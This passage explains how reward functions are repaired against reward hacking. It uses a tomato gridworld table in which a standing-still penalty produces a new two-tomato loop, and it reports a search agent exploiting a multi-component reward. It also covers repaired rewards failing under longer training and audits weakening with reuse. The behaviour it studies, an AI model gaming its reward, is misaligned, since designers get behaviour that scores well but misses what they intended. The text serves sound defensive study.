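Any change to a reward function creates a new one, with its own best policy. Take the learned tomato reward, which gives 1 for every step in a cell with a tomato. Suppose there are nine tomatoes, an episode lasts 100 steps, and the agent can visit all nine in 40 steps. A designer who sees the agent standing at one tomato might subtract 2 for every step on which it doesn't move:

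| Behaviour | Learned reward | With a penalty for standing still | Each tomato counts once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay at one tomato | 100 | −98 | 1 |
| Alternate between two neighbouring tomatoes | 100 | 100 | 2 |
| Visit all nine, then step on and off the last | 39 | 39 | 9 |

The penalty stops the behaviour the designer saw, but the agent can now alternate between two tomatoes for the same reward as before. A test that checked only for standing still would miss this new loop, but a search for positive reward cycles would find it before any retraining. Counting each tomato once removes both loops, provided the agent can observe which tomatoes it has already visited.

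Verma describes a similar sequence in training a search agent. A reward with several components replaced a single score, and the model learned to exploit the combination. The next version of the reward gave credit for the other components only when the answer was correct.

A repaired reward can also fail when training runs much longer than it did during the repair. In the insulin task, agents trained on the reward that PBRR had repaired did well at the original training length but got worse when training continued far beyond it. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* therefore recommends training new agents for the same number of steps as during the repair. A designer who wants to train for longer, or with a larger network, has to check the agent again under those conditions.

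Audit results become weaker evidence the more often they are used to choose repairs. If a designer tries ten repairs and keeps the one with the best held-out score, that repair may also exploit faults in the held-out measure. It helps to keep at least one measure and some environments out of every decision until the last repair is finished.
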